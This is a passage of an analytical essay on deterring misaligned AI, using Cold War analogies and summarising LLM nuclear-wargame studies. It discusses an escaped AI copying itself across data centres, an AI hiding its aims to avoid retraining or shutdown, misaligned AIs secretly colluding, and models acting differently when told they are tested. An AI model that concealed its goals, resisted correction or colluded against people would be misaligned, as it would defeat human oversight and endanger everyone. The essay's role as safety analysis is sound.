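Governments would have more trouble finding something to hit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an escaped AI could put copies of itself in data centres around the world. A government might then have to bomb neutral countries or its own territory. It might also have no clear threshold to defend, because people could lose control without any event as visible as an army crossing the 17th parallel. The paper argues that this could happen through a series of small, sensible decisions to rely on AI, until switching it off would be too disruptive.

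Restraint might not keep the AI safe. Its developers would probably retrain or shut down a system they found to be misaligned, even if it had done no harm. The AI would then gain little by holding back without hiding its aims, and might do better to hide them.

An AI could also wait for deterrence to weaken. Nixon escalated more freely once China had become less likely to fight, and an AI whose power was growing could expect a similar shift in its favour. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people, because they could come to outnumber us and control more resources. Deterrence might therefore only postpone an attack, though the delay would give people time to find the problem.

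An AI's power might grow more slowly than this. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI able to improve itself has the same reason to fear more capable systems, including its own successors, that people have to fear advanced AI: they might not share its goals. The argument does not apply to an AI that has learned how to pass on its goals reliably. It also gives an AI less reason to avoid copying itself than to avoid improving itself, and copying is enough for the scenario in Cold Takes.

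### Deterring the builders

Governments could also try to deter one another from building a dangerous AI, which is the main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe that it already exists. Rivals would have a motive to act because a state that controlled such an AI could dominate them, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone.

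This is deterrence between states. The threat works on officials who value their country's survival, and it protects the public only if those officials stop before the AI escapes. The paper predicts strong pressure against stopping, with some governments accepting a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control because they fear falling behind.

In the early 1960s, American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme, which has been cited as a precedent for preventive action. But Johnson's advisers chose in the end to let China test its bomb. A government today might likewise decide not to attack a rival's data centre, and the rival might rely on that restraint.

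### Would rival AIs protect people?

AI systems from other developers are another obvious candidate for restraining a hostile AI. In November 2026 the leading released models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranked close together, so none was clearly dominant. Such rankings exclude unreleased models.

Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a speculative blog post, argues that many artificial superintelligences would restrain one another. Each would avoid gathering enough resources to be noticed, because it would expect the others to resist any attempt at domination and perhaps destroy the system that made it. According to the post, this would hold even if none of the systems were aligned with human interests.

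However, a rival AI that would fight to avoid being dominated might not fight to save people, and could settle for a share of what they own. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. They might inspect each other's minds to check that a promise was honest, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that both could trust. Something similar happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese AI, both misaligned, make a secret deal and design a common successor. Their governments believe the successor will enforce a peace treaty, but it later kills nearly everyone.

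People have made bargains like this. European governments that had fought one another for centuries divided most of Africa among themselves with little fighting between them. In Vietnam, China stopped threatening to fight once its relations with Washington improved, but it kept sending aid because it still wanted North Vietnam to survive. An AI with no such interest in people's survival would have no reason to keep helping them.

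A deal between AIs might still be hard to reach. Competing companies keep the inner workings of their systems secret from one another, so a company may be better able to inspect its own AI than a rival AI would be. Salib's argument about successors also applies, since two AIs that built a third would both face the problem of controlling it. Some of the rivals might also be well aligned, and one capable AI that cared about people would help them more than several that merely distrusted each other.

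### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, respond to threats. The models play assigned roles, so the results cannot show what a misaligned AI would do when pursuing its own goals. But they give some idea of whether a system trained on human writing is as easy to deter as Johnson was.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026), who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how AI models respond to nuclear threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The thirty or so options ranged from complete surrender to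 all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one.

Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that runs from alerts to actual strikes, and after 18 per cent of those that reached the level of battlefield nuclear weapons. At least one side used such weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The few threats that succeeded came from players that had already shown they would follow through, roughly as China's intervention in Korea made its later warnings over Vietnam credible.

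GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a fixed last turn and lost all of them. When a game had a fixed last turn, it escalated much further and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne suspects that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

The rules may explain part of this. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Johnson could expect no such reward. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He leaves crises with more than two parties, and threats made on behalf of an ally, to future work, so the study did not test a situation like Vietnam.

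League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from a similar game. Their models, playing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, found ways to avoid war, even after one side received additional battlefield nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal matters more than a general tendency to escalate. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which could also explain the difference from Payne's result. If goals matter most, the finding is not reassuring about a misaligned AI, which would be dangerous because of its goals.

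Jacquelyn Schneider, who also studied the SIGMA games of the 1960s, was part of a team that had earlier run wargames with five older models. Schneider and colleagues found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found nuclear choices less common but no easier to predict. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the questions. Anyone trying to deter such a system would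 find it hard to know which threats would work.

The closest thing to a test of third parties is a simple game played by LLMs in Chupilkin (2026), *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. In each round the players choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends when anyone attacks. Each player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, and worst by doing nothing while another attacks. With two players, 65 per cent of the games ended in war. Adding a third player raised that share to 81.3 per cent. Letting two players send each other public, non-binding messages lowered it to 42.5 per cent.

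The third player in this game was another possible attacker with no tie to either of the others. China protected North Vietnam by making clear which side it would take and what would make it intervene. Chupilkin's result suggests that adding rivals without such commitments can make war more likely.

None of these games is a safe guide to policy. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that governments should not plan with language-model wargames without an auditable case that the games are safe, and that for now they are best used to find faults in the models. The SIGMA games were similarly limited because they revealed more about the Americans who played than about Mao.

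### An AI that no one could stop

Bostrom's concept of a decisive advantage is troubling because an AI that had one would have almost nothing to fear from attacking people. By the break-even rule, even a small gain would then make an attack worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares think events are heading in this direction. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their main claim is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

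An AI might be unsure that its advantage was decisive, and this doubt could restrain it. Suppose it values living alongside people at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It should then attack only if the chance of failure is below 10 per cent, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it valued living alongside people at only 50, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. People could therefore make an attack less attractive by making coexistence worth more to the AI. But the doubt shrinks as the AI's lead grows, and an AI certain of success would attack in either case.

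### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs more to lose from a conflict with humans by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. AIs and people could then make many small exchanges over a long period. Salib and Goldstein argue that these exchanges would be worth far more to both sides than a war and so would discourage one, much as trade between countries tends to promote peace. They expect that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little for human safety.

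Trade could restrain an AI partly through deterrence, because the AI would know that attacking its customers meant losing their business. But most of the effect would come from making peace more rewarding. Kissinger did something similar in 1971 when he offered to withdraw American forces from Taiwan once the war in Indochina was over. Legal rights might also reassure an AI that it would be safe if it behaved well, which the threat of destruction could not do.

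Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *Comparative Advantage and AI* objects that this theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it does not show that the stronger party would do worse by killing the weaker one and taking its property. Bargaining does not help someone with no leverage either, since they might be offered nothing better than a painless death. The paper also argues that Europeans traded a great deal with Native Americans, contrary to the claim that they hardly traded, and that Native Americans still lost most of their land.

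The objection is very strong when an AI has a decisive advantage, because the AI could make for itself whatever people sold it and would not need to obey a court. Trade seems more promising while the AI would still lose a lot in a war, because trade could then change a decision that was already close.

### Unseen observers

An AI that dominated the Earth might still worry about someone more powerful elsewhere. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that advanced civilisations or other powerful beings, the "cosmic host", may have preferences or agreements that amount to norms for everyone. He argues that people may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms. Only the prudential reasons might involve deterrence. If the AI expected the host to punish bad behaviour, it might hold back, as the United States limited its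 escalation against North Vietnam for fear of Chinese intervention.

A cosmic host would be a very uncertain protector. China sent warnings and had fought in Korea, whereas no one has heard from a cosmic host or knows what it would punish. It might not care about people at all. Bostrom himself thinks it could be unwise to insist that human norms prevail whatever the consequences. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that the idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether they would come to think alike.

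*Message to Any Future AI* proposes a more direct appeal: telling a future AI that its world may be a simulation built to test whether it is benevolent, so it must always behave as if someone were watching. An AI could answer that a simulation might just as well reward ruthlessness. Without evidence of what the observers wanted, the two possibilities would cancel out.

Fear of punishment might restrain even a dominant AI, because it might give up very little by sparing people. Even a tiny chance of a terrible punishment could then outweigh the gain from harming them. But the AI would need some reason to think that harming people was more likely to bring punishment than sparing them.

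Existing models answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered every model's score, and the average fell from about 21 to 7. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but when it was added, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12.

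The experiment does not show that the models feared punishment. They may have taken the sentence as a hint about which answer was wanted, and Chupilkin does not claim that any of them was faking. But the same models were more willing to go to war when nobody mentioned a test, which shows how fragile this kind of restraint would be.

### The AI's own values

An AI that cared about people would spare them even if no one could punish it. This would not be deterrence, because the AI would have no wish to attack. Caring about people is also the only one of these restraints that would not weaken as the AI grew stronger.

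Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested something close to this. Nine models advised a fictional country that was competing with a neighbour for a resource. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the neighbour could not retaliate, and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory at no risk. The instructions told the models that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model made the final decision 30 times in each of three situations. The table gives the percentage of English-language runs in which each model launched.

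| Model | Losing badly | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 83 | 100 |

Four models always launched when they were already winning and had no need to. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always launched when it was losing, but never when it was level or ahead, even though nothing threatened it. Some models' restraint also depended on language. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. The English figure rose to 93 per cent when Touchent told the model to do all its reasoning in English.

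When Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its English reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent cannot tell whether the moral reasoning caused the restraint. The study presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, so the models might be more careful in a situation they took to be real.

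Soares doubts that good behaviour in today's models is very reassuring. When his interviewer on Clearer Thinking suggested that ChatGPT and Claude mostly try to help, he compared their training to human evolution. Evolution favoured people who had many children, but people developed other desires, and many chose to have few children once they had contraception. Similarly, an AI that was helpful throughout its training might want something else once it had more power. Touchent's results support a weaker version of this worry, since a change of language or a losing position led some of the more restrained models to launch.
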